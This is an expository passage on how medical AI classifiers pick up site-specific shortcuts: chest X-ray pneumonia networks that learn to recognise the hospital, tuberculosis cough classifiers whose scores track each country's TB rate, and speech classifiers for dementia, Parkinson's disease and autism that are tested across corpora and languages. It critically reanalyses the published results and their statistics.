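When Zech and colleagues tested the network trained on both hospitals on each hospital separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as for the networks trained on one hospital. It looks far better than the other two only when patients from both hospitals are tested together, because the improvement comes entirely from comparing patients at different hospitals.

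About 92% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Its AUC is the share of pairs, each with one pneumonia image and one without, in which it ranks the pneumonia image higher, with pairs from the same hospital counted as half right. This equals the average of the two percentages, 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this and got 0.861. The network trained on images from both hospitals reached an overall AUC of 0.931 despite modest results within each hospital, so it must have correctly ranked nearly all the pairs with a pneumonia image from Mount Sinai and a pneumonia-free image from NIH.

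The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana is therefore mostly due to an inflated starting AUC. The network trained on the pooled hospitals had the highest AUC of the three networks in Indiana, so pooling did not make performance worse there. But only 39 of Indiana's images showed pneumonia, so the confidence intervals are too wide to say that pooling helped.

Another network, trained to identify the hospital system, was correct for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One cue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, because when Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each sufficient to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

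Testing at a single hospital does not remove the problem either. A network identified whether portable X-rays at Mount Sinai came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, one of which stored its images with black and white reversed. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the ward images and 32.8% in the emergency ones. The researchers discovered the difference in machines only when they looked at the images afterwards.

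### Changing the disease rate on purpose

The hospitals differed in many ways, so Zech and colleagues also ran an experiment in which only the disease rates varied. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each large hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while varying each hospital's share of the cases.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the two training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
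|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 (0.885–0.914) | 0.641 (0.552–0.730) |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 (0.839–0.882) | 0.650 (0.548–0.752) |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 (0.707–0.772) | 0.732 (0.645–0.819) |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 (0.778–0.836) | 0.703 (0.616–0.790) |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 (0.826–0.871) | 0.683 (0.591–0.775) |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the networks did on internal tests and the further their results in Indiana fell below that. When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, there was no gap. The networks may also have become worse in Indiana, since a network that can lower its training loss by recognizing the hospital may learn less about what pneumonia looks like. This is less certain, because the intervals in the last column overlap heavily.

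### Adding a second hospital

Developers who want a classifier to work in more places usually collect data from more places. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this practice on four public collections of chest X-rays and nine labels. For each label, they trained one network on data from a single hospital and another on data from that hospital and a second one, then tested both networks on new patients from the two hospitals. They measured accuracy separately for patients with and without the disease at each hospital and reported the lowest of the four figures.

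Adding the second hospital lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though it made the training data more like the test data. In 37 of the 47, accuracy rose for patients whose label matched their hospital's tendency, such as sick patients at the hospital with more disease, and fell for the others. Networks that used the hospital as a shortcut would produce this pattern. The networks' representations did encode the hospital, separating any two of the four almost perfectly, including hospitals absent from training. A network shown only an 8 × 8 pixel square from the centre of an X-ray identified the hospital correctly 73% of the time.

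The shortcut may not explain all of the losses. Median worst-group accuracy was only 16% for pneumonia, which suggests the networks missed most cases of rare diseases at the cut-off used. Adding a hospital with few positive cases lowers scores overall and causes more misses, with or without a shortcut. This would also help explain why the losses tended to be larger when the added hospital had less disease.

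Compton and colleagues then removed healthy patients from the hospital with less disease until both hospitals had the same disease rate. In 45 of the 47 cases where pooling had hurt, this balancing did better than pooling alone, but it also beat training on one hospital in only 33 of those. Where pooling had helped, balancing made results worse in 26 of 61 cases, probably because it discarded data.

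Balancing disease rates across hospitals stops the hospital alone from predicting disease, but knowing the hospital may still help a network interpret an image. For example, a faint shadow might usually mean disease on one hospital's sharp scans but nothing on another's blurred ones. A network would then benefit from recognizing the hospital, and what it learned about these two hospitals might not apply at a third.

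### Listening for tuberculosis

Tuberculosis (TB) kills more than a million people a year, and laboratory tests for it are hard to provide in many places where it is common. A phone that could pick out likely cases from the sound of a cough would be a cheap way to decide whom to test. The World Health Organization asks that such a first test detect at least 90% of TB cases and correctly rule out TB in at least 70% of people who don't have it.

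Many published classifiers appear to meet that target easily. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* (Kafentzis and Selisios, 2026) lists 15 earlier studies, five of which reported both sensitivity and specificity above 90%. Four of those five split their data into training and test sets only once. Many papers in the field do not say whether they kept all of each person's coughs in the same set. If a person's coughs are in both sets, a network may recognize the person rather than the disease, as with slices from one brain.

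The largest public collection comes from a competition, the CODA TB DREAM Challenge. *A dataset of Solicited Cough Sound for Tuberculosis Triage Testing* (Huddart, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was made. Clinics in seven African and Asian countries recruited 2,143 adults who had been coughing for at least two weeks. Each stood in a quiet room and coughed about five times towards a smartphone on a tripod, and laboratory tests of their sputum determined the label. The organisers kept back a random half of the participants to test the eleven models, whose AUCs on that half ranged from 0.689 to 0.743.

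The clinics used different phone models, and their TB rates ranged from 10% in India and the Philippines to 44% in Madagascar. Based on the counts for each country, a program that ranked people only by their country's TB rate would have an AUC of 0.68, almost as high as that of the weakest model in the competition.

### Three collections of coughs

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne reported how cough classifiers trained on one collection performed on others. They used CODA recordings from Vietnam, Madagascar and Tanzania, made with one phone model in each country. The other two collections came from Nairobi, where researchers recorded spontaneous and requested coughs, and from clinics in Zambia.

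The researchers used nested cross-validation. They divided the people in a collection into five folds and tested on each fold in turn. They divided the other four further to decide when to stop training, so the test fold played no part in that decision. They then repeated the procedure with a second random division. They kept each person's coughs in the same fold and scored each person by the median of their cough scores. They chose the overall design by its average result on the test folds, and they warn that the internal AUCs may be somewhat too high for that reason.

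The best network learned from the Zambian phone recordings.

| Tested on | AUC | Published 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New people in Zambia | 0.76 | 0.70–0.80 |
| Nairobi, coughs on request | 0.74 | 0.67–0.80 |
| Nairobi, spontaneous coughs | 0.63 | 0.60–0.67 |
| CODA | 0.58 | 0.56–0.60 |

Networks trained on CODA or on the spontaneous Nairobi coughs scored 0.64 and 0.73 on the collection they were trained on, and less than 0.6 on others. Simpler classifiers built on hand-designed sound features did slightly worse on their own collection and also transferred poorly. Which collections were used for training and testing affected the results much more than which method was used.

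The intervals for the outside collections are probably too narrow. Zhang and colleagues tested ten classifiers on the same outside people, but resampled those people separately for each classifier before averaging the ten AUCs. This treats each classifier as if it had been tested on a different group, which shrinks the interval by a factor of about three. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives an interval of about 0.52 to 0.64 for the 405 CODA participants, still clearly below the result in Zambia. The good result on requested coughs in Nairobi is much less certain because only about five of the roughly 38 people in that test did not have TB. Its interval should run from about 0.54 to 0.94.

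### The country in the score

Zhang and colleagues represented each cough using CLAP, a network already trained to match sounds with written descriptions, and measured how far apart different groups of coughs were. Groups from different collections hardly overlapped. Within a collection, groups recorded on different devices or in different places were often far apart, while coughs from people with and without TB were often close together.

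To test whether a TB classifier uses these differences in recording, Zhang and colleagues closely copied the best-performing pipeline from the CODA competition and compared its average score in each country with the country's TB rate. Among people without TB, the average score was 12 points higher for each 10-percentage-point difference in the TB rate, which accounted for 95% of the variation between the countries' averages. Among people with TB, the average score was 13 points higher for the same difference, and the TB rate accounted for 89% of the variation. The regressions cover at most seven countries, but the relationship is very strong. With one cut-off for all countries, such a network would flag nearly everyone in a country with a lot of TB and clear nearly everyone in a country with little, whatever their coughs sounded like.

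The slopes are above 1 because the researchers repeated the TB coughs in training until both classes were equally common, which raises all the scores and spreads the countries further apart. A network that recognized only the country should give everyone that country's TB rate, for a slope of 1, but this balancing would raise its slope to about 1.3 across CODA's seven countries. The observed slopes are close to 1.3.

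Balancing the two classes overall does not remove the link between country and label, as a made-up example with 100 people in each of two countries shows.

| People with TB / without TB | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 40 / 60 | 10 / 90 |
| Balanced by label | 120 / 60 | 30 / 90 |
| Balanced by label and country | 90 / 90 | 90 / 90 |

After balancing by label, two-thirds of the cases from country A and a quarter of those from country B still have TB. The country helps predict the label in every row except the last. In that row, however, ten people from country B have to stand in for 90, and a network may memorise their coughs.

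When Zhang and colleagues balanced CODA by label and country together, the slope fell to 0.33 for people with and without TB alike. But they also switched to a different network, removed sounds above 8,000 Hz instead of 15,000 Hz and trimmed each recording to the cough itself. They acknowledge that this was not a controlled comparison, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from balancing. The fall may also exaggerate the improvement, because the slope shrinks whenever all of a network's scores move towards the middle, even if the network relies on the country as much as before. The TB rate still accounted for 75% to 84% of the variation between countries.

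If a network has absorbed local disease rates, adjusting its scores for a clinic's own TB rate could count that rate twice.

### When the test set has the same shortcut

An outside test doesn't always expose a shortcut. Pavel and Ciocoiu (2025), in *Tuberculosis Detection from Cough Recordings Using Bag-of-Words Classifiers*, trained a classifier on CODA and tested it on three outside sets. In two of them, all the TB coughs came from the Nairobi collection and all the healthy coughs from a different one, and the classifier did very well. In the third, both came from Nairobi, and it did much worse.

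Pavel and Ciocoiu's explanation is that the people without TB were healthy in the first two sets, as in CODA, but had other lung diseases in the third. However, CODA's participants without TB were not healthy, because Huddart and colleagues recruited only people who had been coughing for at least two weeks. It may well be easier to tell TB from good health than from another disease, but the first two sets have a simpler flaw. If Nairobi's microphones raise every score a little compared with the other collection's, the AUC goes up even if the classifier can't recognize TB.

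Testing a classifier on recordings without the cough is a more direct check. *AI-enabled tuberculosis screening in a high-burden setting using cough sound analysis* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.921 for a model that combined coughs with demographic and clinical information, and 0.586 for background noise alone. The lower result is reassuring about noise in the room, but a microphone also changes the sound of the cough itself, and a test on background noise would miss part of that effect.

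### The same people on four devices

In CODA, the country, phone, patients and TB rate all change together. In Zambia, researchers had often recorded the same person on a professional audio recorder and three phones at once, so Zhang and colleagues could change the device while keeping the people and their labels almost the same. They tested only on people who were not in the training data. A network trained on one device generally did worse on the others.

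Training on several devices helped. With the audio recorder as the unfamiliar device, the AUC was 0.675, 0.655 or 0.725 after training on a single phone and 0.732 after training on all three. Each phone recorded nearly the same people, so pooling the recordings added few new patients, and the benefit remained when the team cut the pooled data to the size of a single phone's. But the gain over the best phone was only 0.007, so the main advantage of using several phones is that a developer who doesn't know in advance which one is best avoids relying on a poor one.

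The best device for training was an ordinary Samsung phone, ahead of a professional recorder. Zhang and colleagues suggest either collecting coughs on a wide range of phones or settling on a few devices with known properties. They add that more devices can do harm if each comes from a clinic with its own TB rate, because a classifier can then use the device as a clue to the label.

Judging by this experiment, a new device alone seems to account for only a small part of the loss on CODA. The Zambian network had an AUC of 0.76 on familiar phones, and the one trained on three phones had 0.73 on an unfamiliar recorder. On CODA the AUC was 0.58. But the experiment did not vary the room, the recording distance or the way the app cuts out each cough, which are also part of acquisition.

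### What did and did not carry over

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained a logistic regression without sound, using nine facts that clinics routinely record, including age, HIV status, earlier TB, fever and weight loss. Trained in Zambia, it had an AUC of 0.75 there, 0.65 in Nairobi and 0.66 on CODA. They conclude that cough classifiers transfer badly probably mainly because of differences in how the sound was recorded, since the patients differed for both kinds of model.

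The steadier results make the questionnaire a better starting point than cough recordings, but the evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion about causes. The clinical model's CODA test included all seven countries, while the cough network's included three. Age alone differs greatly between countries, with a median of 54 in Vietnam and 32 in Madagascar, so some of the clinical model's success on CODA may also come from telling countries apart. Patients can also differ in ways that change their coughs without changing their answers to the nine questions. Zhang and colleagues mention airway shape, body size, other lung diseases and coughing habits.

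The clinical model was also affected by shift. Weight loss raised the predicted probability of TB in all three collections. Smoking raised it in Zambia but lowered it in Nairobi and CODA, and previous TB raised it in Zambia and Nairobi but lowered it in CODA. These differences are changes in p(y|x), or at least in a small regression's estimate of it, and balancing the recordings would not remove them.

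The team tried established domain-generalisation methods, which look for patterns that hold across several training sites, but these did not consistently improve the results. Zhang and colleagues think that the collections are too small and unbalanced for these methods, and that TB affects the recordings less than devices and protocols do. Differences in TB rate are a further obstacle for methods that match representations across sites. If the representations matched perfectly between the CODA countries with TB rates of 16% and 48%, the classifier's error rates in the two countries would add up to at least 32 percentage points.

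Large pretrained encoders did not help with coughs as they had with tumour patches. OPERA, an encoder trained on breathing and coughing sounds, did no better than networks trained on general audio. Collections of respiratory sounds are still small and come from a few studies, each with its own equipment, so an encoder may learn features of the equipment as well as of the coughs.

### Why the scores fell in Lima

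*External validation of cough-based algorithms for pulmonary tuberculosis screening* (2026) tested the eleven competition models on 303 coughing adults at health facilities in Lima, Peru. The AUCs fell from 0.689–0.743 to 0.480–0.615, though the competition winner again performed best. The models did better among people aged 35 or over and among those who had had TB before. The paper recommends developing models for particular settings because populations differ in how they cough and in how common TB is. Zhang and colleagues answer that these differences are probably only part of the cause and that recording conditions also play a substantial role.

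The Peruvian recordings followed nearly the same protocol as CODA's, which favours the population explanation. *Cough acoustic analysis using artificial intelligence* is weaker evidence for that explanation than it first appears. It studied COVID-19 in 605 adults in Lima and Montreal and found that classifiers from each city did poorly in the other. However, the Montreal classifier was barely better than chance even in Montreal (AUC 0.53), so its performance could hardly drop in Lima. The two cities' recordings may also have differed, as well as their patients.

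Chest X-rays provide some evidence on the other side. *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (2026) tested seven programs on adults in CODA's seven countries who, like CODA's participants, had been coughing for at least two weeks. With sensitivity set at 90%, the best program had a specificity of 73.5%. Results varied between countries, but choosing a separate cut-off for each population reduced the differences, except in some groups such as people with HIV. Patients in these countries are evidently similar enough for a single program to find TB in every country. But the signs of TB are probably much clearer on an X-ray than in a cough, so the comparison cannot rule out population differences that affect only the sound.

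Part of the fall in Lima may instead come from a change in which people were being compared. In CODA, about 85% of the pairs of one person with TB and one without come from two different countries. The competition's AUCs therefore mostly measured how well a model ranked people from different countries, while the Lima AUCs measured ranking within one city. A program given only the country would rank 72% of CODA's mixed-country pairs correctly but would do no better than chance in Lima. If the winning model had an AUC of 0.615 inside every CODA country, the same as the best result in Lima, it would need to rank only about 77% of the mixed-country pairs correctly to reach 0.743 overall. Its apparent loss of 0.128 would then come entirely from the different mix of pairs, as most of the loss did when Zech and colleagues moved their pooled network to Indiana.

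This also makes the two explanations harder to separate, because a network could recognize Vietnam by the phone or by the older voices. The slope of 1.20 shows that scores depended on the country. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to acquisition, but the regression cannot show which feature of the country the network used.

The competition's organisers could test this without recruiting anyone by calculating each model's AUC separately within each country. If these AUCs averaged about 0.6, there would be little drop in Lima left to explain. If they stayed near 0.7, the drop would be real, and recording new patients in Lima on both a local phone and one of the original phone models would show how much of it came from the device.

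## Screening for dementia and Parkinson's disease from speech in other languages

Alzheimer's disease makes words harder to find, and Parkinson's disease makes the tongue and lips slower and less precise. Researchers hope to detect both from short recordings of speech, which would help people who have no specialist nearby. Speech varies with language much more than coughs do, and in 2026 several teams tested whether their classifiers work in languages missing from the training data. A new language nearly always comes with a new corpus, or collection of recordings, and each corpus has its own speaking task, microphones, patients and diagnostic rules. A drop in performance in a new language may therefore come from these differences rather than from the language itself.

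### Markers that change direction

Lu, Liu and colleagues published *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize* in September 2026. They ran a leave-one-corpus-out test, a leave-one-site-out test with corpora in place of sites. Their classifiers had to distinguish healthy speakers from people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment (MCI), a decline in memory or thinking that does not yet prevent independent living. The table describes the four corpora, which total 663 speakers, as the study lists them.

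| Corpus | Language | Speaking task | Condition | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCMMSC | Mandarin | Pictures, fluency tests and conversation | Alzheimer's disease or MCI | 116 |
| Pitt | English | One picture | Alzheimer's disease or another dementia | 291 |
| TAUKADIAL | Mandarin | Connected speech | MCI | 169 |
| Chou | Mandarin | Pictures | MCI | 87 |

Lu and colleagues measured 70 markers, such as speech rate, pause length and the share of pronouns. For each marker in each corpus they calculated

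d = (patients' mean − healthy speakers' mean) / standard deviation within the groups

A positive d means patients have more of the marker. A marker has a direction conflict if its d is negative in at least one of the four corpora and positive in at least one other.

The silence ratio, the share of a recording without speech, was higher among patients than among healthy speakers in three corpora but lower in NCMMSC. NCMMSC mixes tasks, which could have caused the reversal. In a fluency test, people name as many animals as they can in a limited time, and even healthy people fall silent once they run out of easy ones. In the invented example below, the silence ratio is ten percentage points higher for patients than for healthy speakers on every task.

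| | Healthy speakers | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Silence when describing pictures | 20% | 30% |
| Silence in fluency tests | 60% | 70% |
| Share of recordings that are fluency tests | 50% | 20% |
| Average silence in the mixed corpus | 40% | 38% |

With a standard deviation of 20 points, a corpus of picture descriptions gives d = (30 − 20)/20 = +0.5. The mixed corpus gives d = (38 − 40)/20 = −0.1, even though the disease has the same effect in both. Lu and colleagues do not report how many patients and healthy speakers did each task in NCMMSC, so the real reason may be different.

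They found conflicts in 59 of the 70 markers and concluded that most clinical speech markers reverse when the setting changes. The count alone is weak evidence for this. If a marker had nothing to do with the disease, d would be equally likely to be positive or negative in each corpus. All four signs would agree one time in eight, so about 61 of 70 useless markers would show a conflict. The test also ignores the size of d. In a corpus as small as Chou, the standard error of d is about 0.2, so a small effect could have the wrong sign by chance. Some markers may really reverse, but many may carry little information about the disease.

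Measures of word class were more consistent than pauses and speech rate. Patients used relatively more pronouns and other function words in all four corpora, possibly because someone who cannot find a noun can say "he" or "that" instead. *Screening for early Alzheimer's disease* (Chou, Chang and colleagues, 2024) studied patients at the Taipei clinic that also supplied the Chou corpus. Pronouns made up 5% of content words in early Alzheimer's disease and 3% in healthy speakers. One cut-off is unlikely to suit both English and Mandarin, because Mandarin speakers can leave out many pronouns that English requires. A healthy English speaker may therefore use more pronouns than a Mandarin-speaking patient.

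### The easiest and hardest corpora are both Mandarin

Lu and colleagues also tested frozen encoders. XLM-R, trained on text in 100 languages, converts a transcript into 768 numbers, and wav2vec 2.0 similarly converts audio into numbers. They trained a logistic regression on three corpora and used it to score the speakers in the fourth. For comparison, they trained another classifier on the XLM-R representations with Group DRO, the robustness method that had not helped on Camelyon17's tumour patches. The table gives AUCs per speaker.

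| Corpus left out | XLM-R | XLM-R with Group DRO | wav2vec 2.0, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCMMSC | 0.520 | 0.504 | 0.462 |
| Pitt | 0.739 | 0.735 | 0.502 |
| TAUKADIAL | about 0.85 | 0.857 | 0.835 |
| Chou | 0.968 | 0.969 | 0.955 |
| Average | 0.769 | 0.766 | 0.688 |

The text classifier did no better than chance on one Mandarin corpus and almost perfectly on another, which suggests that language was not the main obstacle. If it were, the English corpus should have been the hardest, because the other three are listed as Mandarin.

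The Chou corpus appears to be the Chinese half of TAUKADIAL, which probably explains the near-perfect result. Luz, De La Fuente Garcia and colleagues (2024), who made TAUKADIAL, report in *Connected Speech-Based Cognitive Assessment in Chinese and English* that it has 507 recordings, 261 in Chinese and 246 in English. Lu and colleagues list all 507 as Mandarin and another 261 under Chou. Both sets of Chinese recordings come from the same Taipei hospital, where each person described three pictures. At three recordings each, Chou's 87 speakers would account for exactly 261 recordings, and the remaining 82 TAUKADIAL speakers for exactly 246.

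If so, every speaker in the "unseen" Chou corpus was also in the training data. Lu and colleagues put the corpus name in front of each speaker's ID, so their software would have counted a shared speaker as two people. Shao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Mandarin Chinese Speech-Based Cognitive Impairment Detection via an Autoencoder*, count 258 recordings in each of the two Mandarin sets, but 140 with MCI in Chou and 131 in TAUKADIAL, a difference that does not fit this explanation. Comparing the audio files would show whether the recordings are the same.

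The results also suggest an overlap. Luz and colleagues' baseline had a balanced accuracy of 59% on new TAUKADIAL speakers, with an interval from 50% to 69%. *Unveil Multi-Picture Descriptions for Multilingual Mild Cognitive Impairment Detection via Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that several other systems also scored below 60% on the test set. It would be very surprising if a simple classifier trained on other corpora ranked the same kind of speakers almost perfectly. The sound encoder performed at chance on NCMMSC and Pitt but very well on the two corpora that seem to share speakers, as one would expect if it recognized recordings from training.

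Only NCMMSC and Pitt would then be fair tests, and XLM-R's average AUC on those two is 0.63 instead of 0.769. The study would have 576 different speakers instead of 663. A marker would also tend to have the same direction in Chou and TAUKADIAL, so the number of conflicts expected by chance would fall from 61 to between 53 and 61, a range that still includes the observed 59.

### Adding a few markers to the text model

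To improve the worst result, Lu and colleagues combined the text model with a few markers. From a list of 24, they chose the four with the highest average AUC in the training corpora and trained a small classifier on them. The combined score is

s = α × marker score + (1 − α) × XLM-R score

With α = 0.5, the average AUC was 0.785, the highest of any method. With α = 0.75, the AUC on NCMMSC, the corpus with the worst results, rose from 0.520 to 0.615. The average includes the two doubtful corpora, but the gain on NCMMSC does not have the same problem, because apparently none of its speakers are in the training data. The 95% interval for that gain runs from −0.004 to 0.195, so it could be due to chance.

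It is also unclear why the markers helped. Two of the four chosen for the NCMMSC test were pause duration and speech rate, which Lu and colleagues had described as unstable. On their own, the chosen markers had an average AUC of 0.629, while a classifier given only the lengths of the recordings and transcripts reached 0.580. Using more markers lowered the average, to 0.538 with all 70.

NCMMSC may be hard because of its mixed tasks, its mixture of diagnoses, its recording conditions or a combination of these. Lu and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the task by comparing picture description with "connected speech", and found that 29 of the 70 markers changed direction. But TAUKADIAL's speakers also described pictures, so the comparison does not isolate that effect. Recording the same Mandarin speakers while they describe a picture, take a fluency test and chat would isolate it.

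### A second Mandarin site

In *CogBench*, Feng, Luo and colleagues (2025) also found a large loss without a change of language. They trained four small networks on audio from either NCMMSC or ADReSSo, an English corpus, to distinguish Alzheimer's disease from everything else. A third corpus, CIR-E, came from older people in Jiangsu, China. The table gives macro-F1 (the mean of the two classes' F1 scores), averaged over the four networks.

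| Trained on | ADReSSo (English) | NCMMSC (Mandarin) | CIR-E (Mandarin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADReSSo | 60.5% | 45.2% | 32.1% |
| NCMMSC | 35.6% | 81.6% | 48.6% |

The scores of networks trained on NCMMSC fell by 33 points on CIR-E, from another Mandarin site, and by 46 points on ADReSSo, which is in English. A program that never diagnoses Alzheimer's disease would score 41% on CIR-E and 34% on ADReSSo, so the networks had lost nearly all their ability to detect the disease on both. Two of the English-trained networks had stopped distinguishing between people on CIR-E, where they scored 23.12%, exactly what a program would score by diagnosing Alzheimer's disease in every recording. Without AUCs, one cannot tell whether a new cut-off would have restored any of the networks' performance.

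Part of the loss may come from inflated performance on NCMMSC. Feng and colleagues note that NCMMSC's healthy and impaired speakers differ in age, so a network can do well there by detecting age. CIR-E is balanced for age, which removes that shortcut. CIR-E is also small, with 153 recordings from 54 people, only 16 of whom have Alzheimer's disease.

Retraining only the final layer on target data gave mixed results. One network trained on NCMMSC improved from 36.7% to 58.6% in English, while the other three hardly changed. When the networks were trained on English and retrained on NCMMSC, three of four got worse. Those before and after scores may not be comparable, because the scores after retraining seem to be for three diagnoses and the earlier ones for two.

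Feng and colleagues had more success with Qwen2-Audio, a large language model that accepts sound. They fine-tuned it on NCMMSC to distinguish Alzheimer's disease, MCI and good health. It then scored 71% on NCMMSC and 51% on CIR-E, compared with 18% to 24% for the small networks on the same CIR-E task. Fine-tuning on English barely helped, raising the model's CIR-E score from 26% to 28%. Language may be one reason, but the English corpus also has no MCI label, and almost half of CIR-E's recordings come from people with MCI.

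### Moving the average healthy speaker

Some speech tests for Parkinson's disease avoid words altogether. Patients repeat "pa-ta-ka" as fast as they can, which shows how well they coordinate their lips and tongue. Hernandez, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Cross-lingual Dysarthria Detection in Parkinson's Disease*, used such recordings in Czech, German and Colombian Spanish. A frozen speech encoder turned each speaker's recordings into one representation, x. The researchers then moved every speaker of a source language towards the target language:

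x_shifted = x − μ_source + μ_target

Here μ is the average representation of a language's healthy speakers in the training data. The method assumes that changing the language adds the same amount to everyone's representation and that the disease has the same effect in every language.

They calculated the shift from healthy speakers so that it would not include the effect of the disease. Suppose a feature averages 2 for healthy Spanish speakers and 3 for Spanish speakers with Parkinson's disease, and 5 and 6 for the corresponding Czech groups. The healthy averages differ by 3, and adding 3 to the Spanish values aligns both Spanish groups with the Czech ones. If developers instead averaged all the Spanish speakers, half of them patients, the Spanish average would be 2.5. With only healthy Czech speakers available, the shift would also be 2.5, which would move the healthy Spanish speakers to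 4.5 and the patients to 5.5. A cut-off halfway between them would be 5, the average for healthy Czech speakers, so about half of the healthy Czech speakers would get a false alarm. Matching features across sites causes the same problem when the sites have different shares of patients. Healthy speakers are also easier to recruit than patients.

Hernandez and colleagues trained on patients and healthy speakers of two languages and on healthy speakers of a third language, then tested on the third. These results are for HuBERT, one of three encoders, before and after the shift.

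| Target language | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 0.35 ± 0.11 → 0.93 ± 0.05 | 0.98 ± 0.02 → 0.43 ± 0.10 | 0.665 → 0.680 |
| German | 0.28 ± 0.06 → 0.65 ± 0.09 | 0.90 ± 0.04 → 0.54 ± 0.07 | 0.590 → 0.595 |
| Spanish | 0.29 ± 0.06 → 0.83 ± 0.09 | 0.99 ± 0.02 → 0.61 ± 0.10 | 0.640 → 0.720 |

The low sensitivity before the shift came largely from the training data. When Czech was the target language, every Czech speaker in the training data was healthy, so a classifier could learn to associate Czech with being healthy, much as networks learned to associate a hospital with pneumonia. The shift removed this clue. The classifier then found many more patients but also wrongly flagged many more healthy people, and the average of sensitivity and specificity improved clearly only for Spanish. With XLS-R, an encoder trained on many languages, that average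 fell for all three target languages, from 0.695 to 0.56 for Czech.

The paper emphasizes gains in F1, which for HuBERT rose from 0.48 to 0.74 in Czech, from 0.39 to 0.61 in German and from 0.44 to 0.74 in Spanish. But when half the speakers are patients, calling everyone ill gives an F1 of 0.67, which is higher than the German result. The researchers chose cut-offs meant to catch at least 90% of patients, though, so some false alarms were expected. An AUC would show whether the shift also improved the ranking of patients above healthy speakers. The intervals describe variation over folds and random seeds, and some are too narrow for the number of people. For example, with 50 healthy Czech speakers, a specificity of 0.43 has a binomial interval of about ±0.14.

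When training also included patients who spoke the target language, shifted HuBERT representations gave averages of 0.745 for Czech, 0.69 for German and 0.71 for Spanish. Including these patients raised the average by about 6 points for Czech and 10 for German, but did not improve the result for Spanish.

Before the shift, a simple classifier could identify a patient's language 96% of the time, even though everyone said the same three syllables. Afterwards it was right about a third of the time, no better than guessing. But each language comes from a single corpus, so the classifier may have been detecting differences in microphones or rooms. The shift would also remove an average difference between microphones. That makes it useful in practice, but it is still unclear how much of the original loss came from language. Applying the same shift between two Spanish corpora would help answer that.

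### A few examples from the target language

In *Cross-Lingual Parkinson's Disease Severity Assessment Using Pre-trained Speech Embeddings*, Pals and Tejedor-Garcia (2026) trained classifiers to tell from recordings of people reading aloud whether the speaker was healthy or had mild or severe Parkinson's disease. They first trained on one language alone (zero-shot), then added 49 short segments per class from the target language (few-shot). The table gives the average F1 over the three classes.

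| Source → target | No target examples | 49 segments per class |
|---|---|---|
| English → Italian | 53.7% | 71.0% |
| Spanish → Italian | 37.8% | 67.7% |
| Italian → English | 47.1% | 64.0% |
| Spanish → English | 52.7% | 66.9% |
| Italian → Spanish | 35.2% | 56.5% |
| English → Spanish | 42.4% | 52.9% |

Examples from the target language helped in every case, and scores in the source language changed by less than two points. The adapted classifiers did about as well as classifiers trained on the target language from the start. Italian-trained classifiers, for instance, scored about 65% in Italian.

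It is less clear how much the source language contributed, because Pals and Tejedor-Garcia did not train a classifier on the 147 target segments alone. If such a classifier had scored just as well, the foreign recordings would have been unnecessary. The 49 segments per class also come from fewer than 49 people, since one person's reading yields many segments. The published scores are probably somewhat high, because the researchers tried 16 combinations of encoder and classifier and reported the one that did best in the target language.

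Pals and Tejedor-Garcia may have removed signs of Parkinson's disease when they tried to make the recordings comparable. Their software cut out silences and made all segments equally loud, but unusual pauses and a quiet voice are typical of Parkinson's. When they listened to speakers the classifiers often misclassified, they noticed pauses and changes in volume that were missing from the processed segments. Some other errors were unavoidable, because the "mild" class included people with Parkinson's whom doctors had rated as having normal speech.

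### Autism in Finnish, French and Slovak

In *Classification of Autistic and Non-Autistic Children's Speech*, Kakouros and Myllylä (2026) trained classifiers on two of three languages and tested them on the third, using 88 measurements of pitch, loudness and voice quality.

| Language left out | Autistic / non-autistic children | Accuracy | Accuracy if every utterance is called autistic |
|---|---|---|---|
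| Finnish | 6 / 6 | 68% | 84% |
| French | 6 / 3 | 28% | 57% |
| Slovak | 37 / 29 | 56% | 56% |

Kakouros and Myllylä report moderate transfer to Finnish and Slovak, but neither result beats labelling every utterance autistic. The French result is so low that reversing every answer would give 72%. This could happen if the speech markers of autism change direction between languages, but with only three non-autistic French speakers, one or two unusual voices could have the same effect.

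The recording settings are another possible cause. In Finland and Switzerland, the autistic children spoke in therapy groups, while the other children spoke in discussions arranged for the study. The Finnish autistic children may have spoken more expressively because they knew the clinician. A classifier could therefore learn to recognize the setting instead of the condition, which would not help with the Slovak recordings, because all the Slovak children talked to the same experimenter. Pitch was an important feature in all three languages, but the other useful features differed.

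### What a new language changes

A change of language first changes the sounds, even in a test without words. German speakers tend to time their speech by stressed syllables, while Czech and Spanish speakers give syllables more equal time, and this can affect how they repeat "pa-ta-ka". In the encoder that Hernandez and colleagues examined, the average for healthy German speakers was 2.5 units from the Spanish average and 2.6 from the Czech, while the Czech and Spanish averages were 1.5 apart. German also benefited least from the shift. If language changes rhythm in ways that vary between speakers, moving everyone by the same amount cannot correct for those changes.

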